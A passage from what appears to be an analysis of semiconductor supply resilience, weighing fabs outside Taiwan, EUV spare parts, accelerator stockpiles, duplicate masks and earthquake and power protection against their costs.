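| Duplicate mask capacity | New designs and replacement masks if a mask shop stops | No public figure | Depends on a small supply of writers |
| Earthquake and power protection | A shorter recovery, and fewer lost wafers | No public figure | No public figure |

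Of the measures in the table, only fabs in other regions could replace Taiwan's output for years, provided that packaging and HBM are also available outside Taiwan. These fabs would still depend on ASML, as Taiwan's do.

Spare parts and trained engineers address that dependence more directly. A year's supply of parts for every EUV scanner would probably cost much less than the €8.2 billion that ASML earned from all service and upgrades in 2025. However, building a large stockpile quickly would delay new machines.

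A stock of accelerators held outside Taiwan would protect buyers against any kind of stoppage, but it is expensive while chips are scarce. A stock equal to 13 weeks of Nvidia's late-2025 production would cost about $13 billion to make. The larger drawback is that those chips would sit idle. If the stock grew in line with sales, buyers would always be three months behind, with about 20% less computing power in use than they could have had, to guard against a stoppage that might never happen. Holding the same stock will be much less of a burden once supply catches up with demand.

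A second mask shop would mainly protect future products. Extra copies of existing masks at a second site would be quicker to arrange.

Protection against earthquakes and power cuts addresses events that fabs have already faced, such as the two costly earthquakes that hit TSMC. Backup power can keep a fab running through a short outage, but it can't replace the grid during a long blockade.

The American and European programmes spend most of their money on fabs. Chipmakers and their customers decide how many spare parts, masks and finished chips to hold, and they have little reason to pay for protection that would mostly benefit others.
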